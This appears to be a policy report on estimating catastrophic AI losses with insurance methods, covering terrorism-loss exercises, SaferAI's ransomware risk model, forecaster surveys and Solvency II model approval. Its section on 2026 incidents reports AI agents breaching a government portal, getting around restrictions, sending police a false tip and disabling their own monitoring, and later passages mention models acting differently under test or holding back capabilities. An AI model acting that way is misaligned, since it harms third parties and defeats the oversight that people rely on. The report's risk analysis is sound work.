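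Scenarios can test how an insurer's staff respond to a crisis as well as test its finances. In May 2026, Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, released the events of a scenario to insurers in stages over three weeks. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) reports that the regulator treated the exercise as a "fire drill" to see how prepared firms were and how quickly they responded, and did not use it to validate their models. This seems a sensible use of a scenario whose probability nobody knows.

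The US Treasury goes furthest in inventing unprecedented events. The federal government pays 80% of an insurer's terrorism losses above a deductible, so it wants to know what an attack could cost. For its 2024 survey, which Carpenter and colleagues reproduce in *Dark Speculation*, the Treasury described a car bomb in Atlanta containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. It specified the street corner, the time of day, the wind and the contaminated area, which stretched about 10 kilometres from the blast. Insurers had to estimate property damage, business interruption and workers' medical costs.

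The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) gives insurers' loss estimates for a hypothetical terrorist attack, which total about $10.1 billion. More than half of this would fall on captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. The government would pay about $4.5 billion, nearly all of it to captives, although it could recover the money later through a surcharge on commercial policyholders. The exercise was informative because officials could hardly have guessed this distribution from past claims.

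The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) uses a scenario closer to the risks of AI than earlier ones, in which terrorists blow up a cargo jet over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specified that the explosion destroys all property within 100 metres, half of it between 100 and 300 metres, and a quarter between 300 and 500 metres, and that cloud services return in four stages over a week. The Federal Insurance Office reports that the resulting estimates of insured losses total about $14.6 billion, of which about $12.9 billion falls under cyber policies and only a small part comes from the explosion.

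Insurers can make such estimates because the Treasury specifies the event and most of the damage, which they apply to policies they have already sold. The totals are therefore only as accurate as the Treasury's assumptions. They also omit small insurers, which the Treasury exempts, and liability claims, which it excludes because they are too hard to project. An estimate cited by the Treasury puts liability claims at 12% of losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Omitting liability would be a much more serious problem for AI developers, because their own losses from a catastrophe would largely be court-ordered payments.

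The survey also does not cover how likely the attack is, so what the insurers reported is compatible with very different expected losses. If a bomb like the one in Atlanta has a 1-in-1,000 chance of going off each year, the expected insured loss is about $10 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is about $100,000.

### Which doubts the methods reduce

Insurers make the most progress in estimating how much a given event will cost. After each storm, Clark's clients compare the model's estimates with their actual claims and send the data to her firm, which uses it to correct the model. Data on thousands of damaged houses can improve the model's damage estimates in a single season. But that season adds only one year to the evidence on how often such storms occur, so estimates of frequency improve far more slowly.

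Doubts about a model's structure are harder to reduce. An insurer that runs two models of the same storm risk may get 1-in-200 losses of €200 million and €400 million. At least one model is wrong, but the insurer cannot tell which. If it settles on €300 million, it accounts for the disagreement in its capital without resolving it. The same is usually true when insurers rely on expert judgement or crude multiples.

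Scenarios help insurers list possible events. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the third group to the second, so insurers can estimate its cost. But nobody can count the events that remain unimagined, so an insurer cannot say how complete its list is, and any allowance it adds for missing events is a guess.

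For AI, this suggests that estimates of what a specified incident would cost could become useful fairly quickly, at least for harms that resemble losses insurers already cover, such as a cloud failure. Estimates of how often such incidents will happen would rest mainly on judgement for much longer. A regulator that wanted both should ask for them separately, because multiplying them into a single expected loss would obscure how weak the frequency estimate is.

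## How catastrophic losses from AI are estimated

Researchers have started to break losses from AI into smaller parts, as catastrophe modellers do with hurricane losses. They have made the most progress on cyberattacks, because there are records of attacks from long before AI could help criminals carry them out.

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate catastrophic losses from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of cyberattack. AI developers usually test whether a model has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it does. SaferAI's method also estimates the resulting damage in dollars per year, which an insurer or regulator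 could compare with other risks.

### From test scores to dollars

The researchers began by choosing scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, and their lists of these allow 560 combinations. They kept nine, ranging from amateurs who redirect a company's invoice payments to state hackers who steal weapons designs. They favoured attacks that are already common and dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists sabotaging critical infrastructure.

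They then split each scenario into four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers further split the probability that an attack succeeds into probabilities for stages such as entering a network, running malicious code and spreading to other computers. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every stage does. Experts estimate the probability of each stage assuming the attacker has completed the one before, so the researchers can multiply the probabilities.

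The third step is to estimate all these numbers for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases. An outside expert reviews each scenario. To test this review, the researchers sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three.

To account for AI, the researchers use two benchmarks as measures of what a model can do. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench is a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers rank the tasks in each by difficulty, then ask experts, "If this is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, how likely is a gang using that model to get through this stage?" Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts discuss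 their answers as a group and then estimate again.

This takes a lot of work. One scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security professionals.

The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones leading to it. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the loss. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of losses. Each run uses only one expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about several stages, the calculated loss reflects their pessimism about all of them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and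 colleagues, 2026) also uses a Bayesian network.

### One ransomware attack in numbers

The scenario that the human experts worked on involves gangs of about ten people. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software, copy the data, encrypt the original and demand a ransom of around $100,000. Murray and colleagues give these estimates for a world without useful AI:

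| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this type | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Entering the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Finding important systems and data | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spreading to other computers | 65% | 50% to 80% |
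| Collecting the data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% | 60% to 90% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the nine stages gives a success rate of about 6.4%. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would succeed about 128 times a year. The researchers estimate that about 30% of victims pay the ransom, which would bring in roughly $3.8 million. CSIS's *Who Pays?* reports that victims also bear the costs of disrupted operations, lawyers and recovery, so the total damage is much larger. If each successful attack cost the victim $1 million in total, the expected annual loss would be $128 million.

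Now suppose that AI raises the chance of entering the network from 60% to 75% and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 70%, and lets each gang make 300 attempts instead of 200. Together, these modest changes multiply the loss by 2.6, to about $336 million. A developer that tested each capability separately could easily miss the combined effect.

The baseline is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers got the figure of ten gangs by first assuming that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They guessed that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size and that 40% of those attack companies of the right size. They then used survey figures for how many encrypt data as well as steal it and how many break in through software flaws. They estimated the number of attempts per gang in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400,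 and settled on 200.

There would be about one successful attack every 12 years if every factor in the table were at its 5th percentile, and more than 8,000 a year if every factor were at its 95th. The factors are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the researchers simulate combinations instead of multiplying the extremes. If the factors vary independently, the 90% range for successful attacks narrows to roughly a hundredfold, which is still very wide for a type of crime that companies and police have been dealing with for years.

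### What the nine scenarios showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for amateur phishing. Expected losses rose further when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every benchmark task. AI models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the second case is probably more relevant now.

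In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, and this alone can lower an average. The researchers calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. With values of 1, 10 and 40, the average is 13.5. With values of 8, 10 and 12, it is 10, about a quarter lower, although the most likely value is the same. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces losses in these scenarios.

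The simulated experts may also have been too cautious. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacks, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times larger. The human experts weren't necessarily right. People who disagree with the rest of a group should usually be less certain, but some of the nine experts hardly widened their ranges when their answers were far from everyone else's. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

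A more basic problem for a capital requirement is that the spread in the simulation represents experts' uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year. A thousand attacks a year at $100,000 each and a computer worm with a 1% annual chance of causing $10 billion of damage both cost an average of $100 million a year. The 99.5% VaR is about $100 million for the attacks and $10 billion for the worm, yet the two could look identical in SaferAI's results. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risks with very large rare losses, and recommend modelling these separately.

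GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the risk from worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread between computers in 2017 and destroyed or locked data around the world. The report divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to release a worm and the resulting damage, and includes a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters. It concludes that the main obstacle for attackers is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm take control of a computer without its user doing anything. Developers can test whether their models can find such flaws, which may be more useful than the estimate of the total risk.

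A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post presenting SaferAI's method, doubts that multiplying factors is better than asking experts how much damage they expect. The commenter argues that many more criminals will attempt attacks if they become more profitable. In the ransomware example, doubling the success rate doubles the loss, but if this also attracts twice as many gangs, the loss quadruples. SaferAI's method does not model this link, and Murray and colleagues list this omission as a limitation. In the same post, the researchers compare their work to WASH-1400, the 1975 American study of nuclear reactor accidents, whose first estimates were also imperfect. They expect specific disagreements to improve later versions. This seems a good reason to continue the work, but not to base capital requirements on it yet.

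### Catastrophes with no record

SaferAI had crime statistics to start from. For catastrophes without any such record, *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and another estimate their probability and cost. Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors don't know how often the drug will cause liver damage, but they know what it looks like and how to measure it, whereas the list of harms from AI is itself incomplete.

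The paper starts from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total loss. Catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate, and one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely. In the simplest version, the losses follow an exponential distribution, in which large losses become rare fairly quickly.

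Suppose catastrophes happen once in 50 years on average and cost an average of $5 billion each. The expected annual loss is $100 million. There is a 0.5% chance that losses in a given year exceed about $7 billion (the 99.5% VaR), and in years when they do, they average about $12 billion (the expected shortfall).

Carpenter and colleagues distinguish three groups of events. In this example, events of a kind already observed account for 0.002 a year of the total rate, events that people have imagined but not seen account for 0.01, and events that nobody has imagined account for 0.008. An analyst who relies only on history would put the expected loss at $10 million a year and the 99.5% VaR at zero, because the annual chance of any catastrophe would appear to be only 0.2%. Including the imagined events raises the expected loss to $60 million and the VaR to about $4.4 billion. The events that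 nobody has imagined would raise the VaR further, to $7 billion, but the analyst can't calculate that increase.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the people who write the scenarios should be independent of the underwriters who price them. There are good practical reasons to separate the two roles. Someone who has spent months writing a vivid scenario about an AI-designed pathogen is likely to overestimate its probability, and underwriters who chose the scenarios might avoid those that are hard to price.

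Adding detail to a scenario makes its losses easier to estimate but its probability harder to estimate. Underwriters can estimate the losses from a radioactive car bomb more accurately if they know the street corner and the wind direction, but the chance of an attack on exactly that corner in exactly that wind is almost zero. For a useful probability, they have to estimate how likely any broadly similar attack is, and it isn't obvious how similar an attack has to be to count. A scenario writer who supplies the detail should therefore also say which details could change.

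The assumption that catastrophes are independent also looks doubtful for AI. Carpenter and colleagues themselves warn in their August 2026 essay that one AI disaster could raise the risk of others and set off a cascade. A model with a constant rate would underestimate the chance of several disasters in the same year, which matters a great deal for an insurer with enough capital for only one.

### A government exercise for AI

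The same essay proposes that the US government put part of this into practice by adapting its annual terrorism exercise to AI. According to the essay, the Treasury has run that exercise 11 times, at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The essay also cites a modelled attack on nuclear power plants with losses of more than $240 billion, which shows that insurers' methods can be applied to very large events.

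One objection to estimating losses from AI catastrophes is that they could be too large and too unpredictable. Proponents reply that an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological attack would cause many of the same kinds of damage as one carried out without AI, which insurers already have to consider. They add that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001. The comparison with attacks carried out without AI is convincing for property damage and interrupted business, but much less so for a model that escapes its developer's control, which has no close equivalent among the events insurers have priced.

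*Dark Speculation* also argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. This would be true of the paper's own process, in which underwriters estimate probabilities. But the terrorism exercise leaves probabilities out, so an AI version that did the same would produce an alarming total cost every year and do little to calm anyone. The government could avoid this by asking a separate group of forecasters for a probability and publishing it next to the cost.

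### What forecasters say about AI catastrophes

Several groups have already asked people to estimate the probability of catastrophic losses from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. The resulting paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), reports that the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts were asked to assume that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

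Taken at face value, the rise in the epidemic's annual probability from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. It also moves the probability above 0.5%, the level a single event must exceed to affect a one-year 99.5% VaR. The safeguards bring it back below that level.

Forecasters disagree more about the more distant future. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with about 2% for the median superforecaster. For human extinction from AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Participants had months to discuss their reasons and could earn money for good arguments and forecasts, but the gap between the groups hardly narrowed.

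On two questions about AI capabilities, these forecasters generally expected slower progress than occurred. Most of the biosecurity experts expected that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Their estimates of catastrophe aren't necessarily too low, since a forecaster could underestimate what AI can do and still overestimate the harm. But an estimate that depends on when AI gains a capability is out of date if AI gains it earlier than expected.

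### Whether such probabilities are good enough to use

*AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. A probability can come from past frequencies, a well-tested theory or someone's judgement. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no such theory, so the estimates rest on judgement. Forecasters who do well on elections and wars have shown that they can tell 30% from 60%, but that is little evidence that they can tell 0.1% from 1%, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it.

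This argument is strong for extinction and weaker for more ordinary disasters. Ransomware attacks leave records of many of the stages in the table, and laboratory experiments can measure how much an AI model helps a novice with a biological procedure. The argument applies partly to the estimate for a billion-dollar cyberattack, because there is good evidence for only some of the steps.

The researchers who make such estimates reply that numbers are easier to correct than words. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, people can see that the model was wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to disprove. One of their scenarios predicts that once AI solves all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per gang will increase so much that security companies would notice. They admit that the cause would be hard to prove, because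 AI models and criminals' habits are changing at the same time. They would also like to publish predictions before experiments that compare how people perform with and without AI.

Another approach is to give less precise estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose work Murray and colleagues describe, place risks in bands that each span orders of magnitude instead of giving exact probabilities. How much precision is needed depends on the decision. If a government won't accept an annual probability above 0.01%, and experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, every estimate exceeds the limit and the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Rough probabilities can also be good enough for deciding which safeguards to build first. Deciding how much capital a developer must hold takes far more precision, because the same range of estimates could mean no requirement at all or one larger than the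 company is worth.

### The incidents of 2026

AI developers now have some data of their own. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. In June, one of these agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

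Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude usually did this by getting around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which their system marked as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal.

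These cases are of limited use as loss data. The losses were close to zero, so nobody can fit a curve to them and extend it to a billion dollars. The companies decided what to look for and what to publish, and most of OpenAI's cases date from May and June alone. The reports also lack a measure of exposure. An insurer with 19 claims needs to know whether they came from 1,000 policies or a million. For AI agents, 19 incidents in ten million hours of work would be a rate 100 times as high as 19 in a billion hours. A regulator could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to report hours as well as incidents, using a common definition.

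Small incidents can help developers estimate the rate of large ones if both follow the same path. Suppose a developer records 20 cases a year in which an agent breaks through a restriction. Monitoring misses one in ten of these, and one in 100 of the missed cases involves an agent with access to something very dangerous. The expected rate of disasters would be 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. The developer can count the cases and test how often monitoring misses them, but has to use judgement to estimate how many of the missed cases involve dangerous access.

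The calculation fails if the same cause defeats several protections. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that watched them. If agents that break restrictions also tend to weaken monitoring, the monitoring might miss half of the cases instead of a tenth, and the disaster would happen once in ten years. So the most informative incidents are probably those in which two protections failed together, even if no one was hurt. The total number of incidents is much less useful, and none of these incidents helps much in estimating the risk from a terrorist who uses an AI model that works as designed.

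### Where AI differs from the risks insurers know

AI developers replace their models within months, so a model's safety record is always short. If a model has been in use for six months without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate of catastrophes is about six a year, which is too high to be reassuring. SaferAI's method partly avoids this problem by linking risk to benchmark scores, so researchers can look up the estimate for a new model as soon as it has been tested. But the best models went from solving about an eighth of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark in May 2024 to more than half by autumn 2025. Once every new model solves nearly all the tasks, the scores no longer distinguish between models, and the experts have to start again with a harder test. Developers could keep up if the estimates took little effort to repeat. This is the main attraction of using AI models as estimators,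 provided that their overly cautious estimates of quantities can be corrected.

Unlike hurricanes, criminals seek out the weakest defences. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time by email and 8% of the time through software flaws, and all of them use email. If companies cut the success rate of email attacks to 2%, a model that assumes fixed behaviour predicts an 80% fall in losses. If the attackers switch to software flaws, losses fall by only 20%. Murray and colleagues warn that their scenarios will need constant updating for this reason. The scenarios also leave out improvements in defence, which would reduce losses. Insurers already face this problem with terrorism and cybercrime, so it doesn't rule out insurance-style estimates, but an estimate of how much a safeguard helps should include the attackers' next-best option. AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test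 could create a similar problem for developers.

Insurers normally make losses predictable by pooling many independent risks, but copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so their failures may not be independent. Imagine 1,000 companies that each have a 1% annual chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the average total is $100 million a year and the 99.5% VaR is about $190 million. If all the companies use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that one flaw hits all of them at once, the average is still $100 million, but the VaR is $10 billion. A hurricane also hits many houses at once, but a reinsurer can spread its risk by covering both Florida storms and Japanese earthquakes, whereas a flaw in a popular model could affect customers in both places on the same day.

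Murray and colleagues note that if tests miss some of a model's capabilities, because the testers made too little effort or the model held back, every scenario estimate that uses the results will be too low. Averaging more scenarios, or asking more experts who rely on the same tests, would not reveal the error.

Events that nobody has listed are the hardest to account for. SaferAI's researchers chose their nine scenarios partly because similar attacks had happened before. They argue that this is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months, because entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period. That may well be right for the average loss, but it is less convincing for the tail, where a single new kind of attack could matter more than all nine scenarios together.

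A leak term is a standard way for a Bayesian network to allow for causes missing from its diagram. It is a small probability that the harm happens even when none of the listed causes is present. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. A regulator could require developers to use a higher figure and defend it. But no evidence available today could show whether 0.4% or 0.6% is closer to the truth, and that difference can determine whether a 99.5% VaR includes the harm.

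## How regulators approve a firm's own risk model

An insurer that wants to set its capital with its own model faces similar doubts about rare events, and must convince a supervisor that it has dealt with them well enough. The supervisor has good reason to be careful, because a model that gives a lower capital requirement saves the insurer money. In the EU, the model must pass the seven tests in Articles 120 to 126 of the Solvency II directive.

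### From application to decision

The insurer and its supervisor usually begin talks before the insurer formally applies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/460* (2015) requires the application to include, among other things, a technical description of the model, its known weaknesses and a plan for fixing them, the latest validation report, and proof that the board approved the application. The insurer must also state how long it has used the model to run its business, and give its capital requirement under both the model and the standard formula, broken down by risk. With this breakdown, if the formula gives €100 million and the model gives €70 million, the supervisor can see which risks account for the difference.

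The supervisor has 30 days to check that the application is complete, and must decide within six months of receiving the complete version. If the supervisor asks for more information or for changes to the model, the insurer can ask it to suspend the deadline in the meantime. The supervisor must explain a rejection to the insurer, but it must not tell the public that an application was rejected or withdrawn.

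Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority received around 20 applications for the first day of Solvency II, according to a letter by Woods (2015), then its head of insurance. It approved 19 models. Woods's *Reflections on the 2015 Solvency II model approval process* explains that a significant number of other insurers decided to take more time over their models after discussions with the regulator over the previous 18 months. Supervisors probably stop many weak models this way before insurers formally apply, so a high approval rate doesn't mean that approval is easy.

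### The seven tests

Article 120, the **use test**, requires the model to play an important role in how the insurer manages risk and allocates capital. This makes it harder for an insurer to keep one model for its supervisor and another for its managers. Suppose the model calculates that storm insurance in one region needs €40 million of capital, but managers price the policies as if it needed €15 million. The insurer should fail the test, whether its managers don't believe the model or are ignoring a danger. The European Commission's detailed rules also require directors to understand the model's structure, its limits and how much it relies on diversification.

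The **statistical quality** test covers data, assumptions and methods. Article 121, reproduced in EIOPA's *Statistical quality standards*, requires the model to cover all material risks and use credible information, but does not prescribe a method. Under the Commission's rules, an insurer must explain why it rejected the alternatives to each assumption, and identify the circumstances in which the assumption would be false. For example, an insurer that treats storms and share prices as unrelated might say this would be false if a large storm made many insurers sell shares at once. Insurers also need empirical evidence for any diversification they claim, and must allow for diversification failing in extreme conditions.

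The **calibration** test requires the model to give policyholders at least as much protection as a one-year 99.5% VaR, even if it uses another measure or period. An insurer that models single large disasters over three years might use the loss it has a 1.5% chance of exceeding in that period, because a 0.5% chance each year adds up to about 1.5%. But this figure is too low if most of the risk falls in the first year, so the insurer has to show how the risk is spread over the three years.

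Woods calls projecting a 1-in-200 shock "inherently a difficult and uncertain undertaking". His staff therefore used their own yardsticks, sometimes expressed as ranges, to check insurers' calibrations for risks such as credit and longevity. They also compared the calibrations with other insurers' figures. The directive also lets supervisors make insurers run their models on a benchmark portfolio, which helps show whether two insurers' figures differ because of their risks or their models.

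The **profit and loss attribution** test compares the causes of each year's results with the risks in the model. If an insurer loses €50 million and can trace €20 million to storms and €15 million to share prices, the other €15 million may have come from a risk the model leaves out. This is one of the few tests that can reveal a risk nobody thought to include, but only after that risk has cost the insurer money.

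Article 124, reproduced in EIOPA's *Validation standards*, requires validation to include regular tests of the model's results against experience and of their sensitivity to key assumptions. Validators must be independent of those who built the model. They rerun it on the same data to check that the result is stable, and they carry out a reverse stress test, which looks for the most probable events that could ruin the insurer. If raising a storm's annual probability from 0.4% to 0.6% increases the capital requirement from €80 million to €200 million, the insurer does not automatically fail validation, but it must explain the increase and show how its managers take this sensitivity into account.

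An insurer must document its model well enough for a knowledgeable outsider to understand it and reproduce its results. It would fail this requirement if only one employee knew why the model assumed less damage to newer houses. The insurer must also record when the model does not work well, including where it omits risks or relies on poor data.

Under the test for **external models and data**, any model or data an insurer buys must meet the same standards. An insurer that uses another company's hurricane model, for example, must understand it in detail, including its limits. If the supervisor asks how the model assigns probabilities to storms, it isn't enough for the insurer to reply that the supplier keeps this secret.

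### Changing an approved model

Insurers need to update their models, but they could use a series of updates to undo what the regulator approved. The regulator therefore also approves a policy that defines major and minor changes. Major changes need new approval, and so does a combination of minor changes that amounts to a major one. For example, five changes that each cut the capital requirement by 3% would together cut it by about 14%. Adding a new type of risk or a new business unit to the model also requires approval, and insurers must record every change and the reason for it. British insurers report their changes to the regulator every quarter. Regulators also watch for capital requirements that gradually fall.

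### Permission for an imperfect model

Under the EU's rules, a model that fails any test should not get approval, even if the fault is small. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP12/23* (2023), which proposed reforming the British rules, says this had often led to long approval processes and disproportionate work for firms and the regulator. An EU-wide checklist refers to 194 separate tests and standards. The British reform, which took effect at the end of 2024, reduced their number and lets the regulator permit a model with known limitations if it also imposes a safeguard.

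One safeguard is a capital add-on, which is the regulator's estimate of how much the insurer's capital requirement would rise if it corrected the model. If the model gives £200 million and a corrected version would give £212 million, the insurer can use the model but must hold the extra £12 million until it fixes the problem. The other safeguard is a restriction on the insurer's business or on its use of the model, such as a limit on selling policies that the model handles badly.

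The Prudential Regulation Authority's policy on add-ons, *Solvency II* (2024), keeps these exceptions small. The regulator expects an insurer's add-ons for model limitations to total less than 10% of its capital requirement. If the corrected figure is at least 15% higher than the model's, the regulator expects to treat the error as significant, which rules out permission. In the example, a corrected figure of £235 million would be over that threshold, because it is 17.5% higher than the model's £200 million.

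Insurers may also raise the model's result to allow for a known weakness. The Prudential Regulation Authority's final policy statement, *PS2/24* (2024), records that 12 respondents also wanted to make adjustments that lower the requirement, for example when they had bought reinsurance too late in the year to include it in the model. The regulator agreed only to consider this in rare circumstances. Five respondents wanted to keep some adjustments for the long term or indefinitely, but the regulator insisted on plans to fix the underlying problems. These decisions seem sensible, since an insurer would otherwise have little reason to repair its model.

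The final policy is weaker in two other ways. The regulator dropped its plan to make each insurer disclose its add-ons for model limitations, so policyholders may not know that their insurer's model has a recognised fault. The six-month limit for decisions is no longer legally binding, and the regulator promises only "reasonable efforts" to meet it.

### Who uses internal models and what they cost

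Few insurers go through this process. Grochola and Schlütter (2023), in *Discretionary Decisions in Capital Requirements under Solvency II*, cite EIOPA figures showing that 56 of 2,458 insurers used a full internal model in 2020 and 91 used a partial one, which covers some risks and leaves the rest to the standard formula. Together they made up 6% of insurers. In 2023 the British regulator oversaw 30 approved models.

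One reason is the cost. British insurers estimated that a new application cost them £20 million on average and a major change £1.75 million, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. They thought the reform could cut application costs by up to 25%. Insurance Post's *PRA plans fee for Solvency II internal model approval* reports a proposed fee of £80,000 to £268,000, far less than insurers spend on preparation. The cost would matter less to the AI developers that California regulates most heavily. They have annual revenue of over $500 million, so £20 million would be at most about 5% of one year's revenue.

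Grochola and Schlütter also studied 49 listed insurers and found that larger and more solvent ones were more likely to use internal models. Insurers less exposed to interest-rate risk were more likely to model it themselves. The researchers infer that insurers mainly model risks they have already learned to control. If AI developers could choose which risks to model, they might similarly pick common cyberattacks and leave out the risks that worry people most, so a regulator should choose the risks instead.

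### A check on one insurer's figures

Once an insurer has used a model for some years, outsiders can compare the model's results with what happened. A 2023 backtest in the *European Actuarial Journal* did this for a large German insurer, using 28 quarterly values of its own funds and solvency capital requirement (SCR) from 2016 to 2022. The own funds had an annual volatility (a measure of how widely they move) of about 7.5%, and their quarterly changes fitted a bell curve well. Extending this curve to a 1-in-200 year gave a loss of about 12% of own funds, but the insurer's SCR was about 39%, roughly three times as much. On the study's central estimate, a loss as large as the SCR would occur less than once in 50,000 years.

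The researchers found similar results for other insurers, including one that used the standard formula. They concluded that the rules overstate risk and suggested combining the SCR with an estimate based on observed volatility. Their formula would cut this insurer's requirement by about a fifth.

The backtest is good evidence that the insurer's own funds moved less in ordinary quarters than its SCR would suggest. The 95% range for the volatility is about 5% to 10%, and even 10% would imply a 1-in-200 loss well below the SCR if changes in own funds followed a bell curve. The movements may have been smaller partly because managers respond to losses during the year, for example by selling risky investments.

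However, a seven-year period has only about a 3% chance of containing a 1-in-200 year. Suppose the insurer also faced a disaster with a 1% annual probability that would destroy 40% of its own funds. There is a 93% chance that the disaster would not happen in seven years, and the data would then look the same as if the risk did not exist. The backtest would still give a 1-in-200 loss of 12%, although the true figure would be close to 40%. So the backtest can't show that the SCR is too high for the 1-in-200 year it is meant to cover. A backtest of an AI developer's model would have the same weakness, and would be even less useful because most of the danger lies in events that have never happened.

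### An AI developer's application

Suppose an AI developer applies to use its own model to set its required capital. The model covers cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control over AI. Like SaferAI's, it combines test scores with experts' estimates. The regulator has defined the loss as harm to other people, and the developer estimates a one-year 99.5% VaR of $8 billion.

The developer could pass the documentation test today. SaferAI has published its assumptions and the steps of its calculation. The developer could do the same, and keep the experts' answers and the code so that an outsider could reproduce the $8 billion figure. It would have to disclose the many circumstances in which the model does not work well, but it would not have to fix these weaknesses to pass.

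A frontier developer's risk model could pass the use test with some work. The developer would need records showing that the model's estimates affected its decisions, for example that it delayed a release because stronger safeguards would cut the estimated loss from $12 billion to $8 billion. Developers' existing frameworks mostly tie such decisions to dangerous capabilities, so managers would have to change how they decide. Regulators should be careful about demanding this too early, because managers could rely on bad estimates instead of simpler rules that work better.

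The test for external models and data would also take work to pass. The developer could study public benchmarks in detail, but it would struggle to justify replacing human experts with AI models, which SaferAI did for most of its scenarios. Nobody can fully explain why a language model estimates a probability at 60% rather than 50%. The developer could compare the AI's answers with those of human experts on many questions, or use only human experts.

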